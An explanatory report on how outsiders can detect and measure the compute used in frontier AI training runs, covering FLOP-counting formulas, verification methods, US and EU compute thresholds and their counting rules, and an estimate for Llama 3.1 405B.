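# Detecting and Measuring Frontier AI Training Runs from Outside

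## What a training run is, how its compute is counted, and who can observe it

Outside detection of AI training means establishing, without relying on the developer's word, that a large training run is under way and how much computation it has used. Regulators want this information to apply the law, and cloud providers want it to know what their customers are doing. Foreign inspectors might one day need it to check compliance with a treaty. Independent researchers already make such estimates, mostly to track how fast the field is moving. They all want to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The largest training runs take well over 10^25 FLOP. The similar term FLOP/s refers to the number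 of these operations performed per second.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends the use of compute as a threshold on the grounds that it correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

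### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a language model, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the token that follows. The software then calculates how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and updates them all. This process is one iteration, and a training run repeats it many thousands of times, from the first update to the finished model.

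Inference is running a model to produce outputs without changing its parameters. A chatbot does inference when it answers a question, generating one token at a time. The same chips can be used for training or inference, so an observer who finds a data centre full of AI chips cannot tell from that alone which they are used for.

Developers usually train a model in stages. They first pre-train it on a huge body of text, then post-train it, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and, increasingly, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, such as writing a proof or a computer program. A checker or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the model may make dozens of them for one problem, each thousands of tokens long, before a single update. Training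 by reinforcement learning therefore includes a lot of inference, which makes it harder to report the two as separate totals.

This mattered little while post-training was small. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, estimated that supervised fine-tuning added about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3 405B, Meta's 2024 model, but calls this figure an educated guess. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, it puts post-training at about 20% of total training compute. Post-training's share has probably grown since, but most developers do not publish the split.

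Large training runs have a regular rhythm because thousands of chips work on each iteration together. In this arrangement, called synchronous training, each chip calculates on its own slice of the data, and then all the chips exchange the resulting corrections, called gradients, before any can begin the next iteration. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate, about once a second. Because each step waits for the slowest chip, this happens across the whole cluster at once. Inference has no shared rhythm. Requests arrive at random, the serving software adds and drops them at every step of token generation, and separate copies of the model do not wait for one another, so the fluctuations in power spread over a broad band of frequencies. The evidence is better for the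 training pattern, because the paper uses an existing model of it from research on grid stability. The paper's model of inference is new and is based on how serving software schedules its work.

### Two ways of counting

The first method starts from the model. For a dense network, one in which every token passes through every parameter,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in one iteration. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes roughly four more. Training tokens are all the tokens the model processes during training, with repeats counted each time. For Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the Joint Research Centre uses this rule to get 2.43 × 10^15 FLOP for an example of 1,000 tokens. It puts the total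 for pre-training at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which part of the network consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion per token takes about as much compute per training token as a dense model with 50 billion parameters. Using the full trillion in the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of 20.

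The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

"Chips" is the number of accelerators working on the run, "time" is how long they ran, and the peak rate is the most operations per second one accelerator can perform in a given number format. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic; the rest is lost while chips wait for memory or for each other. The European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) list both methods, as an architecture-based and a hardware-based approach. The Frontier Model Forum represents the large developers, and its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute calls the model formula more precise and often preferable, but accepts the hardware formula as a valid first pass.

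That ranking suits a developer, who knows all the inputs, but for an outsider it is nearly reversed. Of the two inputs to the model formula, an outsider can learn the parameter count only if the developer publishes the model's weights, and the number of training tokens only if the developer states it. On the hardware side, an inspector can count chips, a cloud provider has a record of how many it rented out and for how long, and peak rates are on public data sheets. A chip maker in league with the operator could misstate those rates, so a careful verifier would compare the chips with reference chips or take a few apart. Nobody outside can observe the remaining input, utilisation, directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND think tank, reports that utilisation runs from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload,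 the hardware and the skill of the engineering. The range is narrower for training, and the paper describes about 50% as common.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip introduced in 2022, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Each chip peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster performs 100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^19, useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.5 million seconds.

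The number format matters as much as the utilisation. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, at some loss of precision, and the H100's peak speed roughly doubles from 16 bits to 8. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, regardless of precision, so a training run using the faster format reaches a compute threshold sooner.

| Utilisation | Days to 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | Days to 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit |
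|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59 | 29 |
| 30% | 39 | 19 |
| 40% | 29 | 15 |
| 50% | 23 | 12 |

The 8-bit column is somewhat high, since memory and network do not speed up as much as the arithmetic and utilisation would probably fall. Still, an observer who knows only that 100,000 H100s trained a model for 29 days would calculate 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP assuming 16-bit numbers at 30% utilisation, or 2.5 × 10^26 assuming 8-bit numbers at 50%. Even with an exact count of chips and days, the total is uncertain by more than a factor of three, and the observer cannot tell whether the run crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

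The count of "useful" operations can be lower than the number the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when computing the corrections. The Frontier Model Forum excludes this recomputation from training compute on the grounds that it adds nothing to the model's capability. If a developer recomputes the whole prediction step, the chips do about eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the six in the formula. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOP utilisation, which counts only unique operations, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes the repeats. Measurements from the chips are evidence about the hardware figure, while "6 × parameters × tokens" gives the model figure.

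Having two formulas does give a verifier something to compare. The Joint Research Centre recommends that regulators require both estimates from each developer and treat a large gap between them as a warning sign. Baker and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which the verifier asks how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation).

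If the operator of the cluster above declares a 16-bit run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP over the 29 days, the implied utilisation is about 20%. If the verifier believes 40% was achievable, half the chip-hours are unexplained, enough for a second run of the same size. But an honest operator with mediocre engineers would produce the same numbers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. The method therefore depends heavily on knowing what utilisation is achievable.

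### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Detecting a training run" can mean determining whether training is happening, how much compute it has used, or whether it belongs to the same run as work done elsewhere or earlier. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for the others.

Workload classification means using outward signals to determine whether a chip or cluster is training a model, running one, or doing something else. One such signal is a power trace with a pattern that repeats once per second. The pattern would look much the same on the first day of a training run as on the sixtieth, so it isn't enough to determine the run's total compute.

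A cloud bill sets a firm upper limit on how much compute a customer could have used for training on that provider's machines, but it doesn't show how much the customer did use for training. For example, a bill for 70 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour) could come from training a model on 100,000 chips for 29 days, or entirely from answering users' questions.

Whether work belongs to the same run is the hardest question to answer from physical evidence. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP at one site, then copy the parameters to another site and continue there for another 6 × 10^25. The model's total compute would pass 10^26 FLOP even though neither site did so alone, and the only link between the sites would be the copied parameter file. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, points out that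 the distinctive traffic of training, the exchange of gradients, stays on a cluster's internal network. The traffic that crosses the site boundary is modest and intermittent and can look like ordinary data transfer.

Even with complete records, two observers could give different compute totals for the same model if they define a training run differently. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out of the count any branches that a developer trains and then discards, and would count separately trained models as one if the developer later trains them together. The Joint Research Centre warns that the idea of a discrete training run is becoming ambiguous as developers train continuously and in many stages, and it asks at what point a modified model becomes a new one.

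### Observation points and trust

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of who could observe what. They consider a demanding case, in which a state determined to cheat uses thousands of AI chips for months. In their scheme, the operator first declares confidentially which large clusters it owns and what it does with them. The verifier then checks that the declared work took place as described and follows the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large cluster is missing from the list. They identify six layers of verification, which are sets of methods that could each in principle make all of these checks. The layers fail for different reasons because they rely on trust in different things.

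One layer sits inside the AI chip, where security features could make the chip keep signed records of the work it runs. This layer offers the most direct view, but the verifier has to trust the chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware, and the chip is in the operator's building. Such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

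Two layers attach separate devices to the chips. Network taps copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, and a trusted computer compares it with the declared work. The traffic has to be unencrypted, or the operator has to hand over the key. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw. Both methods require trust in the device instead of the chip, and both sides can examine a simple device before it is installed. Kimpson and colleagues say that a power meter outside the operator's control does not require trusting the operator. This is true of the reading itself, but the reading covers all of the site's power only if someone has also checked for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, a precaution that Baker and colleagues include.

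The other three layers, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, depend on people. They rely on the chance that, in a large workforce, someone will disclose a secret run or lie about it unconvincingly. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, and a secret run would need many of the same skills. Detection would be less likely if the team were small and well vetted, or if AI systems took over the engineering. Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's consent, but a third country then has to believe the agency.

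In this scheme, satellite images, public information, inspections for hidden clusters and workload classification are only supplements, because each either is too narrow to complete any part of the job or can clearly be evaded. Most of the evidence available today still comes from sources like these.

| Observation point | What it can show | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | Every input to both formulas, and which earlier work belongs to the run | The developer, for everything |
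| Public evidence (papers, released weights, news) | Parameters of open models, announced clusters, sometimes token counts | Whoever published it, often the developer again |
| Satellite image | Buildings, cooling and power equipment, hence a rough limit on chips | The image supplier; nobody on site, though the operator may disguise the site |
| Cloud provider's records | Chips, hours, the customer's identity | The provider, and its checks on who the customer is |
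| Chip counters | Operations, memory traffic and power for each chip | The chip maker, and whoever controls the firmware |
| Power meter | Total energy and, if it samples fast enough, the rhythm of training | Whoever installs and guards the meter |
| Inspector | Number and type of chips, wiring, signs of tampering | The inspector, and the operator's list of sites unless other evidence leads to the rest |

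Inspection is the least technical method and could begin at once, given access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and distributed training could let many small data centres act as one. Counting chips gives one factor in the hardware formula but doesn't show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to infer this from readings such as power consumption against a well-resourced state.

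The sources that are ready now tend to require the most trust. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as deployable today, and metering built into the chip as still in need of research. The counters already on an H100 register operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against an adversary because software can reach them through the firmware. Baker and colleagues judge their own six layers similarly. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance with little preparation, but an operator could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until those layers have had much more research and testing.

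## Laws that rely on developers to count their own compute

Under laws that set compute thresholds, developers decide which operations to count, add them up and use the total to determine whether the law applies to them. Officials can ask questions afterwards, but the developer holds most of the records needed to answer them. The US threshold is ten times the European one, and only the European one comes with detailed rules for counting.

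### The American threshold: 10^26 operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first to use the 10^26 figure. Developers above it had to report to the federal government and describe their cybersecurity and risk management. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the trigger as a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes it as a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which is closer to the order's text. The difference between a run and a model matters when a model is trained in two runs, as in the two-site example above, and only the combined total is over the threshold. Including integer operations matters less today, but chips can do some of the arithmetic on integers, and those operations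 aren't FLOP.

The order also required owners to report the location and computing power of any cluster in a single data centre, on a fast internal network, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is just under that threshold with 16-bit numbers and almost twice the threshold with 8-bit numbers. The order named no number format, so an owner could have argued that such a cluster was above or below the threshold. Still, an official could have checked a cluster report more easily than a training report, by visiting the building and counting chips. Even at full utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold needs 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

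In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to tell the bureau about any model or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. Officials could have checked the series of reports for inconsistencies, such as a company declaring a huge cluster but no training, though the companies would still have supplied every figure. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final, and no general federal duty to report training compute has replaced it.

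California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have covered models that exceeded this threshold and cost more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, the cost was to be calculated at average market prices for cloud compute. Outsiders could therefore also have used cost to estimate whether a model was covered, but the answer would have changed with those prices. The 10^26 run described earlier needs about 70 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million and the law would have applied, but at $1.40 it would cost $98 million and the law would not have applied.

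SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before face stricter duties, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Revenue is much easier to check than compute, because accountants already audit it.

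California does not appear to collect the compute figure. The California Legislature's (2025) digest of the bill lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, but not a compute total. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) notes, but a developer that estimates that its model used 8 × 10^25 operations does not send the state a figure it could dispute. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but the final law does not. It does protect employees who report violations, and an employee who has seen the training logs may be the most likely person to expose a false count.

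New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill originally combined the compute threshold with a dollar threshold, as SB 1047 had. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts this approach with the early draft of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law and added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Officials in that office are responsible for questioning developers, but developers still count their own compute.

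Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could let someone outside the company check its records. But if only developers above a compute threshold must hire an auditor, those whose own count falls just below it would not have to, even though their counts most need checking.

### The European threshold: 10^25 FLOP

Once a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass this threshold in about three days at 40% utilisation.

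The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began in August 2025, explain how to count compute. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model able to generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

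A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate is above the threshold notifies the Commission then, perhaps months before the model exists. Otherwise, it has to keep track of the total through training and for as long as the model remains in use. In the notification, the provider describes how it calculated the compute and reports the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, although the guidelines allow enough error that the second digit means little.

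Under the guidelines, a modified model also never counts as a new one if the original provider does the work or has someone do it on its behalf. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and compute from every later stage counts toward the same total. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If that company doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The drafters evidently expected that even a paying customer might be unable to find out or estimate how much compute a model's training had used.

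A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The further the model's compute exceeds 10^25, the more heavily the Commission will weigh it against the provider's claim. Even without a notification, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can fine a provider that should have notified it. Someone has to notice the model first, which is one reason independent estimates of particular models matter.

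### What the European count includes

Providers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For the hardware formula, the European Commission instructs providers to calculate each period separately and add the results if the number of chips changes during a run, and to use a weighted average of peak rates if the chips are of different types.

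An example in the annex to the guidelines shows that whether a model reaches the compute threshold for a general-purpose model can depend on the assumed utilisation. An image model was trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. The Commission took the GPU-hours from the developer's documentation and assumed 50% utilisation. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP, right at the threshold. At 40% utilisation, it would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

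The architecture formula can also undercount compute. It counts six operations per parameter per token, which leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text that the model considers at once. The guidelines allow this shortcut if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the context length, a condition that every large model meets easily. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom the Commission cites for the rule, apply the condition instead to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents one token, so the guidelines appear to contain a mistake. For a model as wide as Llama 3 405B, with 16,384 numbers per token, the omitted work by Kaplan's formula is about 4% of the counted work when the context is 8,000 tokens long and about two thirds when it is 131,000. Developers have usually trained on long contexts for only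 a small part of the run, which limits the error, but a developer that used them throughout could follow the guidelines and report far too little compute.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. The guidelines set a general rule that providers should count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, then apply it to particular cases.

| Computation | In the total? | The Commission's reason |
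|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | It updates the model's parameters |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes | The developer had to generate them all to select the good ones |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes | Part of the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can download | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
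| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research, and data experiments that fail | No | Only the researchers learn from them |
| Training a larger model in order to distil it into this one | No | None given |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers | No | None given |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None given |

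Developers therefore have to count only some of the work they discard. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used for all 100. If it abandons an experimental run and keeps only what its staff learned, it can leave the run out. Reinforcement learning resembles the first case, so the model's failed attempts should count under the general rule. The guidelines do not state this in their examples. California's law does mention reinforcement learning, but it has nothing comparable on synthetic data.

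Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, produces the widest gap between a model's legal total and all the compute that contributed to it. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then uses that model to teach a small one, which takes 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small model gains part of the large one's ability, but its legal total includes only its own training and the generation of any private teaching data. An outsider inferring that total from the small model's performance would probably overestimate it.

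### An estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP

If a developer estimates that it used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, that estimate is below the European threshold of 10^25 and gives it nothing to notify. With a 30% margin of error, the true total could be anywhere from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines attach no probability to this margin. If every value in the range were equally likely, there would be a 31% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. If the errors followed a bell curve with 95% of cases inside the margin, the chance would be about 23%.

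The same doubt applies to any estimate between roughly 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25. A model that took 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP could have an acceptable estimate just under 1.0 × 10^25, so a developer can exceed the threshold by up to 30% without breaking the rules on estimation. A cautious developer would notify once its estimate reached 0.77 × 10^25, but the guidelines do not require this, and few developers are likely to volunteer because notification brings expensive duties.

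Most of this error should disappear by the end of training. Before a run, the developer has to guess how efficiently its chips will work and may still be deciding how much data to use. Afterwards it knows the number of parameters and tokens and can calculate the main part of the total to within a few per cent. An official working from a hardware count still has to guess the utilisation. If the run used 10,000 H100s for 26 days with 16-bit numbers, a utilisation of 40% gives 0.89 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the developer's figure, but 30% gives 0.67 × 10^25 and 50% gives 1.11 × 10^25.

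Better measurement cannot settle a disagreement about which computation to count. Suppose everyone agrees that pre-training took exactly 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer also used another model, with 100 billion active parameters, to generate 6 trillion tokens of private training text, and kept one token in ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating all the text took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

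| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.90 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and the text the developer kept | 0.91 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and all the text, as the guidelines require | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Every operation the chips performed, if they recomputed the whole prediction step | 1.32 × 10^25 |

All four totals correctly describe the same work. A developer that arrives at 0.91 × 10^25 has measured correctly but left out something the guidelines include. If it had published the synthetic text, it could have excluded all the compute used to generate that text, and the correct total would have been 0.90 × 10^25.

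The 30% margin of error that the Commission tolerates makes such an omission hard to detect. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be difficult to obtain, and presumably did not mean to excuse a different choice of what to count. But 0.91 and 1.02 differ by only 12%, so an official who saw only the totals could not tell an honest approximation from an omission. The description of the method would reveal the omission, but a provider has to send that description only when it notifies the Commission. A developer that leaves out the discarded text concludes that it is under the threshold and sends nothing. It should still have its assumptions on file, but the Commission would have to know to ask for them.

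Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter responds to every operation the hardware executes, including those the law excludes. Readings from a perfect meter on these chips would therefore support the largest total in the table, and an inspector who compared that total with the legal threshold would accuse the developer of exceeding it by a third. To use physical evidence in a legal dispute, a verifier needs the developer's account of recomputation and discarded samples, and some way to test that account.

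No regulator appears to have publicly disputed a developer's total for a named model. This isn't strong evidence that the totals are right, since developers file nothing for models below the threshold and notifications are not public. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Whether a model crossed the threshold was therefore open to argument for about 39% of the combined list, even though this was the lower threshold, where more developers publish their methods.

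### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models, it can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

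These powers help an official check the total but not fully verify it. Documents could include the training logs, from which the AI Office could calculate the total by both formulas and compare the results. An evaluation measures what a model can do, which is little help in working out how many operations went into training it. If the AI Office obtained the weights, it could count the parameters itself but would still need the developer's figure for the tokens. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also applies to providers outside the Union. The chips behind a disputed total may therefore be in Texas, where an EU official has no right to enter a data center and count them.

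The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. They covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and, for more than 30 companies, missing summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The article does not list training compute among the subjects. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on others' models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. These channels may do more to catch an undeclared model than the document requests, because they can bring in information from someone other than the provider.

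The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the official text of the notification rules, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission does not seem to have published one by December 2026. Once it does, outsiders could compare the list with their own estimates and ask why a model was missing. For now, they can't tell whether a developer has notified the Commission, has successfully contested the presumption, or has counted its compute as 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold.

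The threshold has also been disputed. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. It made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but by April it had not committed to a change. By then, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

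Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act that summer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement. They appear to have left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. A higher threshold would put fewer models under the systemic-risk rules, and perhaps leave fewer close enough to the line to dispute, but it would not reduce the 30% margin of error.

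### The case for and against counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) remains the main defence of the approach. They also argue that a developer who stays under a threshold usually gives up capability, and that the cost of large runs keeps small companies out of scope. They propose using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, with the results of that examination determining what the developer has to do. European law goes further, because its duties apply as soon as the total passes 10^25 and continue while the provider contests them.

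Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the language model company Cohere, argued against relying on compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her central objection is that the relation between compute and risk keeps changing. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023. A year later, Llama 3 8B outperformed it with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in compute is smaller because Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. Training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon, so the newer model did better with about a fifth of the compute. A fixed threshold does not account for such improvements.

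Heim and Koessler can reply that developers with the most compute can use the same improvements, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. This is a good answer if the aim is to watch the frontier, but a poor one if the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, such as real help with a biological weapon, because smaller models will reach that level in time. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. The EU's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP covers part of this gap, if the Commission learns what the model can do.

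Hooker also objects that a model can gain ability in ways the training total doesn't include, such as generating many answers and choosing the best, or using tools. The laws partly address this by counting post-training, and California's specifically includes reinforcement learning. They don't count computation at the time of use, so a developer could get better answers by running a model for much longer on every question without raising its legal total. Evaluations can detect such gains, so Heim and Koessler seem right to insist on a second stage after the filter.

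Hooker is right that multi-stage training, distillation and synthetic data make a model's compute total depend on definitions. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". Both points apply to the run at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, where the developer could do the arithmetic in minutes and still misjudge whether the model crosses the legal threshold. For a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, neither the 30% margin nor the treatment of discarded text would change the outcome. The threshold works well for such models, but becomes unreliable when many developers have totals close to it or a reason to stay just below it.

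Hooker suggests replacing the fixed threshold with one that moves, such as a percentile of the compute used by recent models. This would keep the threshold up to date better than occasional amendments do. But the regulator would need to know how much compute every developer had used, including those below the threshold, who currently report nothing.

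## Estimates of four models from public evidence

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database that is the nearest thing to the record a moving threshold would need. It covers more than 3,700 models and gives training compute wherever Epoch can estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database uses the developer's own total if there is one. Otherwise Epoch prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's parameters and training tokens. Its next choice is to multiply out the chips and hours used, assuming 30–50% utilisation for large runs. If the developer publishes neither set of figures, Epoch can infer compute from the model's benchmark scores.

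Epoch attaches one of three confidence levels to its estimates, each a 90% interval.

| Level | Error either way | Typical evidence | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Everything reported, or only utilisation missing | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Something else missing, such as the number format | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
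| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Credible guesses at hardware and training time | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

Even the narrowest level is far looser than the 30% error that the European Commission allows developers. Epoch also records fine-tuning separately from the main total, while the Commission includes it.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about this model to test all of Epoch's methods. Its parameters and training tokens give the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP calculated earlier. Meta's model card also reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Meta's technical paper reports utilisation of 38–43%, which gives 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10–25% more than the estimate from parameters and tokens.

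Downtime and computation that the model formula leaves out explain most of the gap. Meta measured utilisation while the chips were training, but GPU-hours keep accumulating while engineers replace a failed chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, though it says more than 90% of the time was productive. Removing a tenth of the hours lowers the hardware estimate, at 41% utilisation, from 4.5 × 10^25 to about 4.1 × 10^25. The model formula leaves out about 4% at the context length Meta used for most of the run, and adding this raises the formula's estimate to 3.9 × 10^25. Fine-tuning may explain some of the rest, if Meta's GPU-hours include it.

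Utilisation averaged about 35% over all the reported hours, lower than any figure in Meta's paper. Multiplying GPU-hours by a developer's quoted utilisation will therefore tend to overestimate training compute. An outsider with only the GPU-hours and Epoch's usual utilisation range of 30–50% would have calculated 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the right answer and is well above the European threshold.

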